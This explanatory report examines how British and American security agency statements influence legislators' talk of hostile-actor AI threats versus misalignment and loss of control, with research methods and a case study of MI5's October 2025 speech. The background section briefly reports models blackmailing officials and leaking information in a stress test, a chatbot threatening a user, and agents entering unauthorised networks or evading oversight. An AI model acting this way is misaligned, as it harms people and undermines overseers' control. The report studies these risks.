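# How security agency statements shape the way legislators talk about autonomous AI risk

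## Two kinds of AI threat and the officials who describe them

Officials who warn of threats from artificial intelligence (AI) can mean either of two kinds. The first is a hostile-actor threat, in which someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm. For example, a state may use an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little human direction, to break into another country's computer network. The second comes from a misaligned agent, one whose behaviour conflicts with what its developers or operators intended. An agent working on a harmless task may break into a network that nobody told it to enter, in which case there is no enemy to find or deter.

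Since 2025, the heads of British and American security agencies (the intelligence, domestic security and cyber-defence services) have spoken publicly about AI, and members of the UK Parliament and the US Congress have quoted them. These agencies spend most of their time on spies, terrorists and hackers, so their warnings might lead legislators to focus more on hostile actors and less on misaligned AI. Whether this happens matters because a law that stops spies may do nothing about AI malfunctions.

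### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, lists cyberattacks and weapons development under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions". The UK and other countries had already made much the same distinction in the Bletchley Declaration, signed at a summit in November 2023, which named both "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control". The House of Lords Library, a research service for Parliament's upper chamber, noted this in a briefing for a debate in January 2026.

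Misalignment usually starts in training. Developers reward some outputs and hope that the model learns the right lesson, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Sometimes the reward is a poor stand-in for what they want, which researchers call goal misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which AI systems given feedback on their answers became better at persuading the people judging them, but no more accurate. Sometimes the model learns the wrong lesson from its training, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The House of Lords Library also cites a more serious example, a stress test in which models with harmless business goals blackmailed officials and leaked sensitive information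 inside a fictional company.

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct or stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. This requires a system with the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Misalignment accounts only for the propensity. An agent that enters an unfamiliar network is misaligned from the start, but its operator has not lost control in the strict sense if they notice and switch it off. The early chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you" was likewise misaligned without causing a loss of control in this sense. The experts judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control,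 but they used evidence published before December 2025, so their judgment predates the AI agent incidents of summer 2026.

Loss of control also does not require misalignment. A person can deliberately build a system that is hard to control, whether to harm others or, as the House of Lords Library points out, to protect the system from interference. Other possible motives are a belief that humans should have less control over AI, or an emotional attachment to a chatbot. Such a system does what its maker wanted. If the maker means harm, it is both a hostile-actor threat and a loss of control. People can also lose control without a malicious actor or a misaligned model, when they trust a system too much or let it make decisions faster than anyone can check.

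A single event can involve both threats. Suppose a state uses an AI agent to attack a ministry's network, and the agent then enters a hospital's network without being instructed to. The second intrusion is a case of misalignment, even though the agent belongs to an attacker. A speech about the episode could focus on either intrusion, and the choice would probably change what the speaker asks the government to do.

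Export controls on chips, security for the files that hold a trained model, and sanctions on hackers all aim to keep AI away from people who would misuse it. They do little about a model that misbehaves even when legitimate users run it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests frontier AI models, has a control team and an alignment team for that problem. The control team designs protocols to stop AI systems from undermining human control; in some of them, AI monitors flag suspicious behaviour and humans audit it. The alignment team funds research into training methods that reward the behaviour people want. A few measures address both problems. For example, a test of how well a model hacks is useful whether a person or the model itself picks the target.

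### What the law asks the agencies to watch

MI5 is Britain's domestic security service. The *Security Service Act 1989* gives it the function of protecting national security, "in particular" against espionage, terrorism, sabotage, the agents of foreign powers and attempts to overthrow or undermine parliamentary democracy. It also supports the police against serious crime. Every listed threat has a person behind it, but "in particular" leaves the list open, so the Act's wording alone would allow MI5 to study a danger with no person behind it.

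MI6, the foreign intelligence service, has a narrower remit. The *Intelligence Services Act 1994* confines it to information and tasks concerning "the actions or intentions of persons outside the British Islands". The same Act defines the role of GCHQ, the signals intelligence and cyber agency, in terms of emissions, equipment and encrypted material, and adds a duty to advise on protecting information. That duty is not tied to an adversary, and it covers much of the work of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that most businesses and members of the public deal with. If statute alone decided the matter, a misaligned AI agent loose in a network would be a subject for GCHQ well before it was one for MI6.

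American intelligence agencies divide their work under *Executive Order 12333* (1981), which President George W. Bush last amended in 2008. Its preamble covers the capabilities and intentions of "foreign powers, organizations, and persons, and their agents", with special emphasis on espionage, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) collects foreign intelligence and conducts covert action, but may not perform internal security functions. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence and acts as national manager for the security of the government's most sensitive systems. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) coordinates counterintelligence inside the United States. An American company's model that misbehaves on American servers, without foreign involvement, does not fit easily into any of these roles.

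The Director of National Intelligence already reports on dangers that nobody intends, such as environmental problems. The U.S. Code requires the Director to send Congress an unclassified report on worldwide threats every year, called the Annual Threat Assessment. If the intelligence or armed services committees ask, the Director must also testify about it in an open hearing, and a closed hearing can follow for classified material. The U.S. Intelligence Community lists environmental and natural resource issues among the report's subjects, alongside terrorism and cyber threats. So if the assessment contains little about misalignment, the agencies' remit cannot be the only reason.

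The AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its work covers both kinds of threat. Its researchers study how far AI helps with cyberattacks, whether models behave as intended, and whether a model could copy itself or evade attempts to control it. AISI gets early access to models from the companies that make them, and it publishes much of what it finds.

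AISI is separate from the security agencies but has some links to them. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications". The AI Now Institute (2025), an American research group, took AISI's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to using frontier AI in defence. Adam Beaumont, whom AISI listed as interim director in 2026, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. Even so, a legislator who quotes AISI is quoting published research by a science department rather than the head of an intelligence agency.

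### Why legislators quote them

Security agency statements appeal to legislators largely because the evidence behind them is secret. The *Intelligence Services Act 1994* requires the heads of MI6 and GCHQ to prevent disclosure of what their services know, except for a few purposes. Outside the small Intelligence and Security Committee, MPs and peers do not see the material behind a speech. Members of the congressional intelligence committees can hear more in closed session but cannot repeat it on the floor. Most legislators can therefore use only the part of the evidence that officials state publicly.

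This deference makes sense for threats from hostile actors. Data on how states use AI in weapons work, for example, are often classified, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Deference is harder to justify for misalignment, because the evidence comes largely from laboratory tests that developers, academics and AISI publish, and a backbencher can read those as easily as MI5 can. An agency head who speaks about autonomous AI may be lending reputation more than information, but legislators will still listen when a service that the public credits with stopping bombings talks about software.

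Agency heads also seem independent of party and industry. AI companies have a product to sell, campaign groups have a cause, and the law forbids MI6 and GCHQ to take any action to further the interests of a British political party. But MI5, MI6 and GCHQ all work under the authority of a Secretary of State. *Spook season with McCallum* (2024), a polemical opinion piece about MI5's director general in the left-wing daily Morning Star, complained that audiences take speeches like his for impartial statements, though a politician who made the same remarks "would rightly be seen as partisan". Its point about evidence "too sensitive to share" is still valid, since nobody in the chamber can check the source. The agencies are also becoming less separate from industry. The AI Now Institute noted a run of announcements in early 2025 that major AI companies would bring their frontier models into national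 security work.

### Framing, securitisation and indexing

Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, gave the standard account of framing in 1993. Framing an issue means selecting some aspects of it and making them more salient, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. If officials blame the agent's break-in on a foreign service, the judgment is aggression and the remedy is deterrence and stronger defences. If they blame faulty training, the judgment is something like negligence and the remedy is testing and tighter limits on what agents may do. Framing theory predicts that a legislator who borrows an agency's account of the cause will tend to borrow its remedy too.

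*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a study that uses language models to sort AI policy documents, uses a similar pair of frames. Its national-security rubric treats cybersecurity as a matter of state-sponsored threats, critical infrastructure and international coordination, while its safety rubric treats it as an operational risk to be managed through testing, incident reporting and audits. The models disagreed mainly over which of these two labels a document should get. Real policy texts probably mix the frames much more than the theory suggests.

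Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in *Security* (1998). A speaker tries to securitise an issue by declaring that something valuable faces a threat to its survival and claiming that ordinary rules must give way. The attempt succeeds if the audience accepts it, which is more likely when the speaker has authority. For AI debate, the theory predicts talk of survival, demands for exceptional measures and less patience with normal deliberation.

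It does not predict which threat will get this treatment, or whether the exceptional measure will be more regulation or less. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes an American version in which the threat is defeat by China. It argues that once policymakers equate AI leadership with national security, they treat choices with several legitimate answers as "binary questions of national survival" and decide against regulation. People who fear losing control of AI can also present their threat as a matter of survival. ControlAI, a nonprofit supported by more than 100 British parliamentarians, wants to ban the development of superintelligence, a possible AI system that outperforms humans at all cognitive tasks, because it says losing control of one could threaten human existence. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects to both arms-race talk and "speculative"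 existential risk, arguing that AI companies and safety organisations have used them to take decisions about acceptable risk away from democratic institutions.

Indexing comes from the study of newspapers. In 1990 the political scientist W. Lance Bennett compared *New York Times* coverage of US policy on Nicaragua with the debate in Congress. He found that the range of opinion in the paper followed the range among officials. When opposition in Congress faded, the *Times* carried fewer critical views. Bennett's legislators were among the officials whom journalists followed, so applying indexing to legislatures requires a further assumption, that legislators follow agency heads in the same way. On AI, most legislators are outsiders who depend on what the executive chooses to reveal. If the assumption holds, legislators should give loss of control little attention while agency heads speak only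 of hostile states, and more once an agency head raises it.

### The claim and its rival

The claim being tested is that security agencies mostly describe hostile actors when they talk about AI, that legislators adopt this description, and that policy then follows it. Any one of these parts could be false even if the others were true. Agencies might talk only about Russia and China while legislators still worry about misalignment, or legislators might repeat the agencies' warnings but pass laws for different reasons.

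There is some support for the claim about agencies. In a rare speech at Bletchley Park in May 2026, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, warned of Russian and Chinese espionage and a "narrowing window" for Britain and its allies to stay ahead. She described AI as part of that threat, according to Fortune (2026). In October 2026, the head of MI5 warned that AI could supercharge threats from states and terrorists, according to *UK in 'new era of national security' as AI supercharges rising threats* (Ronald and Paton Walsh, 2026). Two speeches covered in press reports do not establish a pattern, and they do not show how legislators responded.

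The rival claim is that agency authority makes loss of control respectable to discuss, because politicians who raise the subject without quoting an agency such as MI5 risk sounding sensational. A question in the House of Lords did take its wording from MI5's October 2025 warning about autonomous AI systems. But the subject already had some standing in Westminster. The Bletchley Declaration was two years old by then, and AISI's control and alignment teams were at work before MI5 spoke, so the warning cannot have produced Britain's existing measures against loss of control.

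Indexing is compatible with both claims, since it implies that debate will narrow or widen with what officials say. The main claim predicts that speeches citing security agencies will discuss misalignment and loss of control less than comparable speeches that do not, while the rival claim predicts that they will discuss these risks more.

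## How to tell whether a quotation changed a debate

Suppose a peer quotes the head of MI5 on autonomous AI and then asks ministers to test whether models can escape human control. The quotation may have given the peer the idea, or the peer may have worried about this for years and looked for a respectable source. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, would read the same either way. To tell which happened, a researcher would have to know what the peer would have said without the quotation, which nobody can observe. The next best option is to compare the speech with speeches that cite no agency, with the same peer's earlier speeches, or with the debate before the agency spoke.

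Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI. Researchers have studied how parliaments discuss AI and jobs, whose tweets Congress follows, and what state committees worry about, but they have apparently not counted how often legislators cite security agencies on AI. Their studies still provide most of the method needed for the comparison.

### Collecting and coding the record

The researcher begins by collecting every debate, question and hearing on AI in a chosen period. Searching only for "MI5" or "CIA" would find discussions that mention those agencies, but no others to compare them with. In February 2026, for example, the minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the science department's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios. His answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), relied on the government's own risk registers, so a search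 for agency names could easily miss it.

Chueri and Törnberg (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, a study of the politics of AI and work. They collected 1,514,950 speeches made in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched these for a broad set of AI terms, because a later step could remove irrelevant speeches but not recover missed ones. The search found 19,411 candidates, and a language model then picked out the 5,317 that concerned work. Their collection would not be enough for a study of security agencies, because it focuses on floor debates in lower houses, which excludes the House of Lords and the committee hearings where American agency heads testify.

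The raw record also needs cleaning. *Epistemic orientation predicts legislative effectiveness among members of the US Congress* (2026), a study of floor speeches since 1873, removes duplicates, procedural remarks and anything the presiding officer said, then splits long speeches into passages of about 150 tokens (words or parts of words). Passages are a convenient unit for coding, or sorting text into categories under written rules. A coder could record the following for each passage.

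| Item | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Citation | Whether the passage names a security agency or its head as a source for a claim about AI, and which statement it uses |
| Threat | Hostile actor, misalignment, loss of control, another threat or none; a passage can have several |
| Remedy | For example, stronger cyber-defences, export controls, model testing, limits on development, or none |
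| Other authorities | AISI, academics, companies, campaign groups or others |
| Speaker | Party, whether in government, and earlier statements on AI |

An MP who asks whether MI5 uses AI has mentioned the service without citing it.

The coder should record the threat and the remedy separately, because inferring the remedy from the threat would build into the data the link that framing theory predicts. Chueri and Törnberg recorded them separately and found that speeches calling AI a threat to work leaned strongly towards regulation, while those calling it an opportunity mostly favoured investment. The diagnosis and the remedy therefore seem to go together, at least on jobs, although a politician who already wants regulation may choose a threat that justifies it.

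Coders have to read each passage to identify who or what causes the harm, because word counts can mislead. In June 2025, Representative Jill Tokuda asked a witness whether China or Russia "may lose control over their own advanced systems", as Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports. A word count would classify this as a concern about hostile states, though the danger she described was loss of control. Translation can also obscure meaning. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a study of the language of AI securitisation in the US, the EU and China, counts 196 uses of the Chinese word *ānquán* and translates it as "safety", but the word also means "security". Even "national security threat" is ambiguous in Westminster. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer, is leading a push through the campaign group ControlAI to have AI recognised as one, according to Ahmed (2026)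 in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*. A peer who uses the phrase may be repeating a message from a campaign against superintelligence rather than a warning about spies.

There are several ways to write the coding rules. Kubli (2025), in *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing*, had a language model summarise European Parliament debates on AI and propose categories, which researchers then merged or discarded. This is fast, but the categories the model might offer included "AI Risks", which would group a Russian hacker with a runaway agent. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, had researchers draft the codes for a study of reports from 18 US state committees on AI. Two or three researchers independently read each of seven randomly chosen reports and drafted codes. The team then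 agreed on a final list, which one author applied to all 18. Coding agency citations requires separate hostile-actor and loss-of-control categories from the start, because the hypothesis is about the difference between them.

Coders should also know as little as possible about what the researcher hopes to find. Chueri and Törnberg hid each speaker's party and their own hypotheses from the language model that did their coding. For agency citations, blacking out "MI5" and "GCHQ" before anyone classifies the threat would help, since a coder who sees those names may expect it to involve espionage. This works less well for a quotation that everyone recognises.

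In congressional hearings, it also matters whether a member cites an agency to make a point or asks an agency's witness a question and gets the statement in reply. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) includes coding rules that separate "grandstanding" from requests for facts or expert opinion. Researchers have less prior work to draw on for hearings than for floor speeches. *C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset of questions and answers from hearings, describes them as central to legislative politics but understudied.

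### Checking that two people read it alike

A second coder then classifies the same passages, or a random sample of them, without seeing the first coder's answers. The percentage on which they agree is a poor guide to reliability, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

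It equals 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce.

In an invented example, two coders read 50 passages and decide whether each one describes loss of control. They agree on 42, so observed agreement is 42 ÷ 50 = 0.84. Each coder says yes to half of the passages. By chance, both would say yes to a quarter of them (0.5 × 0.5) and no to another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.68.

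Now suppose that the subject is rare and each coder says yes to only five of the 50 passages. Chance agreement rises to 0.82 (0.1 × 0.1 plus 0.9 × 0.9), because each coder says no 90% of the time. With the same 42 agreements, kappa falls to (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.11, and the coders have only one yes in common. Loss of control probably takes up a small part of most AI debates, so if a study reports 84% agreement and no kappa, its coders could still disagree almost completely about which passages discuss it.

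Kappa also depends on how hard the passages are. When Chueri and Törnberg compared their model with the lead human coder on 538 speeches, the kappa for whether a speech was about AI and work was 0.947. When a second person coded 190 speeches that Chueri and Törnberg had picked to be difficult, kappa fell to 0.679, which they call substantial, with 85.8% agreement. A study of agency citations should also report a test on hard cases, because its conclusion would depend on speeches like Tokuda's. A high kappa shows only that the coders read the speeches the same way. If the rules tell them to count every mention of China as a hostile-actor threat, they can agree perfectly and still misclassify speeches.

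### What to measure, and what can mislead

The share of AI speeches that cite an agency's statement shows how widely the statement has spread, but the wording of a debate can inflate that share. Everyone who spoke on the House of Lords question that borrowed MI5's wording was already discussing MI5. In December 2025, by contrast, MPs debated the motion "That this House has considered AI safety" (Parallel Parliament, 2025), so any MP who raised MI5 did so by choice. A fair count would report debates whose motion or question contains the quotation separately from the rest.

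A large share would not show that citations change what people say. To test the main claim against its rival, the researcher can compare how often speeches with and without a citation mention loss of control. It helps to compare speeches of similar length, because a long speech has more room for both a quotation and a mention of loss of control. Ministers also differ from backbenchers. Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more likely to present AI as an opportunity, even after accounting for party family, country and year.

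The influence of campaign groups is harder to account for. ControlAI briefs legislators about extinction risk from superintelligence, and a legislator who attends a briefing may be more likely both to quote MI5 and to worry about loss of control. The invented figures below show how many speeches would mention loss of control if the briefings had an effect and the MI5 quotation had none.

| Speakers | Speeches that cite an agency | Speeches that do not |
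|---|---|---|
| Briefed | 12 of 15 (80%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Not briefed | 1 of 5 (20%) | 11 of 55 (20%) |
| All | 13 of 20 (65%) | 31 of 80 (39%) |

Within each group, speeches with a citation mention loss of control as often as speeches without one. They mention it far more often in the bottom row because most of the citations come from people who had been briefed, so that difference is not good evidence for the rival claim.

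ControlAI has given enough briefings for this to matter. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) states that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026, and credits it with two debates in the House of Lords. The evaluation *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* records that by May the group had 125 signatories to a statement calling superintelligence a national and global security threat. Peers made up 35% of those at the first 140 introductory briefings, and MPs 42%, according to ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. ControlAI lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Clement-Jones as supporters, and both spoke in the House of Lords debate of 8 January 2026. Being listed does not prove that the group shaped their speeches, and some supporters probably signed because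 they already agreed with it.

With the published list of supporters, a researcher can at least compare supporters with each other and non-supporters with each other. The list is an imperfect substitute for a list of people briefed, because some people attend a briefing and do not sign. Even this comparison is difficult in the United States, because a staff member who attended a briefing could draft a speech for a member of Congress who did not. ControlAI reports more than 100 briefings for members and their staff.

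Speakers also choose quotations that suit them. A legislator who already fears loss of control will quote the sentence in which an agency head mentions it, while one worried about China will quote a different sentence from the same speech. A researcher should therefore check what each speaker said before the agency's statement. If a peer was already warning about loss of control in 2024, MI5's October 2025 statement did not give them the idea, though it might have made the subject more respectable for others. The researcher should look for legislators who had never raised loss of control and count how many first do so with an agency's words. Those cases would be better evidence than many quotations from people who have campaigned on the subject for years.

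### Before and after a statement

An interrupted time series tests whether debate changed when an agency head spoke. The researcher takes one measure, such as the share of AI speeches that mention loss of control, and follows it for many weeks on either side of the statement. A common model is

y = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − T)·D + error

Here y is the share in week t, and T is the week of the statement. D is 0 before the statement and 1 from then on. The trend before the statement is b, the jump at the statement is c, and the change in trend afterwards is d. If the main claim is right, c or d will be negative for loss of control after a speech that warns only about hostile states. If the rival claim is right, one of them will be positive after a speech that raises loss of control.

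The model matters because comparing with a plain average can overstate a statement's effect. In a hypothetical case, the share rises by one percentage point a month, from 10% to 15% over six months. An agency head then speaks, and the next month's figure is 20%. That is 7.5 points above the six-month average of 12.5%, but only 4 points above the 16% expected from the existing trend.

Even those 4 points might have another cause. MI5's October 2026 speech came soon after that summer's AI agent incidents, and Parliament sits for only a couple of weeks between late July and mid-October. MPs who talked about loss of control when they returned could have been reacting to the speech, the incidents or both. Comparing Parliament with Congress can help to separate the two, because members of Congress also knew about the incidents but the head of MI5 does not testify to them. If talk of loss of control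 rose equally in both legislatures, the incidents would be the more likely cause. The comparison is rough, since Congress has its own news and its own agency heads.

There may also be too few speeches to analyse. In the 33 parliaments Chueri and Törnberg studied, AI came up in 1.06% of speeches in 2023 and 1.70% in early 2026, and only some of those would concern security. Many weeks would have no relevant speech, and one long debate could look like a surge. Grouping the data by month reduces this problem but makes it harder to separate the effect of an agency's speech from that of an event two weeks earlier.

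The closest existing study, Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), shows both problems. It compared tweets about AI from the public and members of Congress between 2017 and 2019 with *New York Times* articles to test which of the three followed the others. When public tweeting about AI rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), members of Congress posted 22.4% more about AI in the same week. The share of congressional AI tweets about geopolitical competition grew from almost zero to about a quarter, but neither the public nor the newspaper had a detectable effect on those tweets.

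Schiff suggests that members of Congress may look to geopolitical and military experts on that subject. This would fit the claim about security agencies, but he did not measure what those experts said. The missing effect is also weak evidence by itself, because members posted only 187 such tweets in three years. He also warns that outside events could have affected both series, so the results do not reliably show cause and effect.

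### What content analyses have found

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She found that senators often repeated what technology companies told them but dropped the caveats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped AI would one day help with cancer and climate change, but that current systems could not yet do so. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". If senators treat agency heads the same way, they could restate the possibilities in a threat assessment as certainties.

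Another of Leach's examples shows why the order of statements matters. An executive from the chip company Nvidia told senators that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so Booker cannot have taken it from that testimony. Both probably used a common cliché. Anyone studying agency quotations needs a date for every passage, and preferably wording too distinctive for two people to have come up with independently. Leach also coded only the hearings and did not compare them with hearings where companies were absent, so her study cannot show how far the witnesses changed what senators thought.

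The state committees are useful because they wrote about AI outside the field of national security. Migineishvili and colleagues compared their reports with a database of risks drawn from 65 documents, mostly research. Of those documents, 48% discussed AI that pursues its own goals or conflicts with human values, while none of the 18 state reports did. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm were mentioned in 13% of the state reports, compared with 57% of the documents in the database. The committees wrote more about bias, misinformation and public services.

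So legislators can ignore loss of control even when no agency head distracts them. If a debate never mentions the subject, the quotations from MI5 may not be the reason. The comparison between research documents and state committee reports is uneven, as the paper acknowledges, because the research documents were chosen for their lists of risks and the committees had other jobs. Most of the state reports also date from 2023 to 2025, before AI agents caused much public trouble.

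*What Washington Says About AGI* used one language model to search for every member of Congress's public statements on AI and another to score them. About 20 members seemed to take seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can match humans at most cognitive tasks. Most of those who discussed AI brought up China. The search found no substantial quotations from 151 members, and the author calls the scores noisy. The scores also don't show where a member's views came from, so they can't establish whether a member who talks about China listened to the CIA, a company or constituents.

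### Experiments on legislators

Random assignment avoids the problem of speakers choosing their own evidence, because the researcher decides who receives it. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* describes an experiment in which researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each email contained a story about AI, expert information or background on the think tank. Stories engaged legislators about as well as expert information did, according to the same researchers' account for LSE, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). Messages about ethical harm also did as well as those about economic competition, regardless of party. This suggests that a vivid warning from an agency head could get attention even with little evidence behind it. But getting an office to engage with an email is easier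 than changing what a legislator says in a speech, and a think tank does not have MI5's reputation.

Adam Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, studied decisions on pending bills by randomly assigning state legislators to receive research on those bills. He told the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, that he met with about 75 legislators in an unnamed Southern state and had briefings ready on 16 bills. His briefings gave legislators new information, but a quotation from MI5's director general is public, so there may be no uninformed group left to compare with.

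Legislators also learn from one another. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes another study, which found that when members joined a new committee, their usual allies began voting with them more often on that committee's subjects. On AI and security, the colleague they follow might sit on an intelligence committee. An agency could then influence legislators who never cite it, and a comparison of speeches that cite the agency with speeches that don't would miss that influence or even treat it as evidence against an effect.

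A parliamentary research service could randomise the source named in a briefing, even though nobody can randomise what the head of MI5 says. Half of the interested members would get a warning about loss of control attributed to MI5, and the other half the same warning attributed to AISI. Any difference in their later speeches would come from the name. A survey could also ask members where their views came from, though people do not always remember accurately who persuaded them. Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states about AI, so such a survey is feasible.

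### Whether one fear crowds out another

The claim about security agencies depends on the assumption that attention to one danger takes attention from another. The best evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested the common complaint that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from bias, misinformation and job losses. In three experiments in 2024, they recruited 10,800 people (9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain). Some participants read five headlines about existential risks, others about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. They then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much each would matter.

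The existential headlines raised people's estimates of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent fall in concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. People in the third experiment rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

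This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among dangers, but weaker evidence about Parliament or Congress. The participants were members of the public, recruited online, who read headlines rather than a warning from an intelligence chief, and no group read specifically about hostile states or spies. The experiments also tested whether fear of catastrophe displaces everyday concerns, not whether a security agency can turn attention from misaligned AI to foreign enemies.

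Legislators' time is limited, even if their capacity for worry is not fixed. A peer may have only a few minutes to speak in a debate, and a committee can hold a limited number of hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that covers the same experiments, notes that they do not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The coding scheme allows a direct test in speeches because it records the threat in every passage. If members who cite MI5 give more of their speeches to hostile actors and less to loss of control than they did before, then hostile actors have taken speaking time from loss of control, regardless of what the members privately fear.

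## How one MI5 sentence travelled through Parliament

Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, gave his annual speech on threats to Britain on 16 October 2025. Most of the speech, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, dealt with terrorists and hostile states. He reported that MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2020, that MI5 was investigating 35% more people for state threat activity than a year earlier, and that it had tracked more than twenty potentially lethal Iran-backed plots. He introduced AI near the end as "one last risk I can't ignore".

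In the AI passage, McCallum gave 28 words in total to terrorists, who try to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance, and to states, which use it to manipulate elections and sharpen cyber attacks. He gave about 90 to MI5's own uses of AI, such as finding the one image with a gun in it in a large collection. He gave another 150 or so to "potential future risks", by which he meant autonomous AI that "may evade human oversight and control" with no terrorist or foreign power behind it. He said MI5 had to look ahead to these risks too.

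He hedged the warning heavily. He said he would choose his words carefully because there was a danger of "hype and scare-mongering". He was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", and he described himself as, on the whole, a tech optimist. He said terrorists were "already" trying to use AI, but he spoke of autonomous systems as something still to come. He added that AI might never "mean" us harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm.

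McCallum did not explain why an AI system might evade control, and he proposed no law or test. He said only that people would expect MI5, GCHQ and AISI to be thinking about the problem. In Entman's account, a frame includes a problem, a cause and a remedy, so a legislator who wanted to do more than repeat the warning had to find the cause and remedy elsewhere.

By word count, the passage does not fit the claim that security agencies talk about AI mainly as a weapon for enemies. A legislator who wanted to talk about Russia or terrorism could still have quoted the 28 words. Outside the House of Lords debate of 8 January 2026, nobody quoted them in the main parliamentary exchanges on advanced AI up to June 2026.

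Press reports kept some of McCallum's caveats. The opening sentence of Holden's (2025) Reuters report included McCallum's denial that he was predicting science-fiction disasters. LBC's headline, *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI*, was more alarming, and its article opened with "rogue" AI, a word McCallum had not used, but it also quoted his remark about Hollywood. Anyone who read past the headlines would have seen the caveats.

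### The first questions to ministers

Six days after the speech, a peer submitted a written question (HL11251) asking the Home Office what it thought of McCallum's remarks and what it was doing about autonomous AI threats to national security. The peer named MI5's director general but left out his caveats. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, answered on 5 November. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, carries both the question and the answer.

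Lord Hanson credited McCallum with the view that AI's "misuse or loss of control poses serious risks". McCallum had used neither term, and he had described autonomous systems as a possible future risk. Hanson then said the Home Office was working with the intelligence agencies and technical bodies to make AI systems follow human values and their operators' intentions, "to reduce misalignment risks". The rest of his answer covered AI for defence, cyber-security standards, tests for harmful capabilities and American investment in British data centres.

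This exchange is the speech's clearest effect on the parliamentary record. A Home Office minister had to explain what his department was doing about misalignment, and he probably would not have done so that autumn if McCallum had spoken only about spies and terrorists.

The next two questions went to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and neither mentioned MI5. In HL11310, on 24 October, Baroness Eaton, a Conservative, asked whether the government had assessed the risk to national security from superintelligent AI (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, referred her to AISI, whose subjects include chemical and biological weapons, fraud and loss of control (Parallel Parliament, 2025). HL11455, on 29 October, was about what powers ministers were considering over superintelligent AI that threatened national security. According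 to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd answered that data protection, competition and equality law already applied to AI, and that the government would take further steps "where required".

Within a fortnight of the speech, the subject had changed to superintelligence, which McCallum never mentioned. ControlAI was already linking superintelligence to national security before he spoke, in its *Campaign Statement*, which also calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. The idea in the two questions did not come from MI5, but it is unclear from the questions where it did come from.

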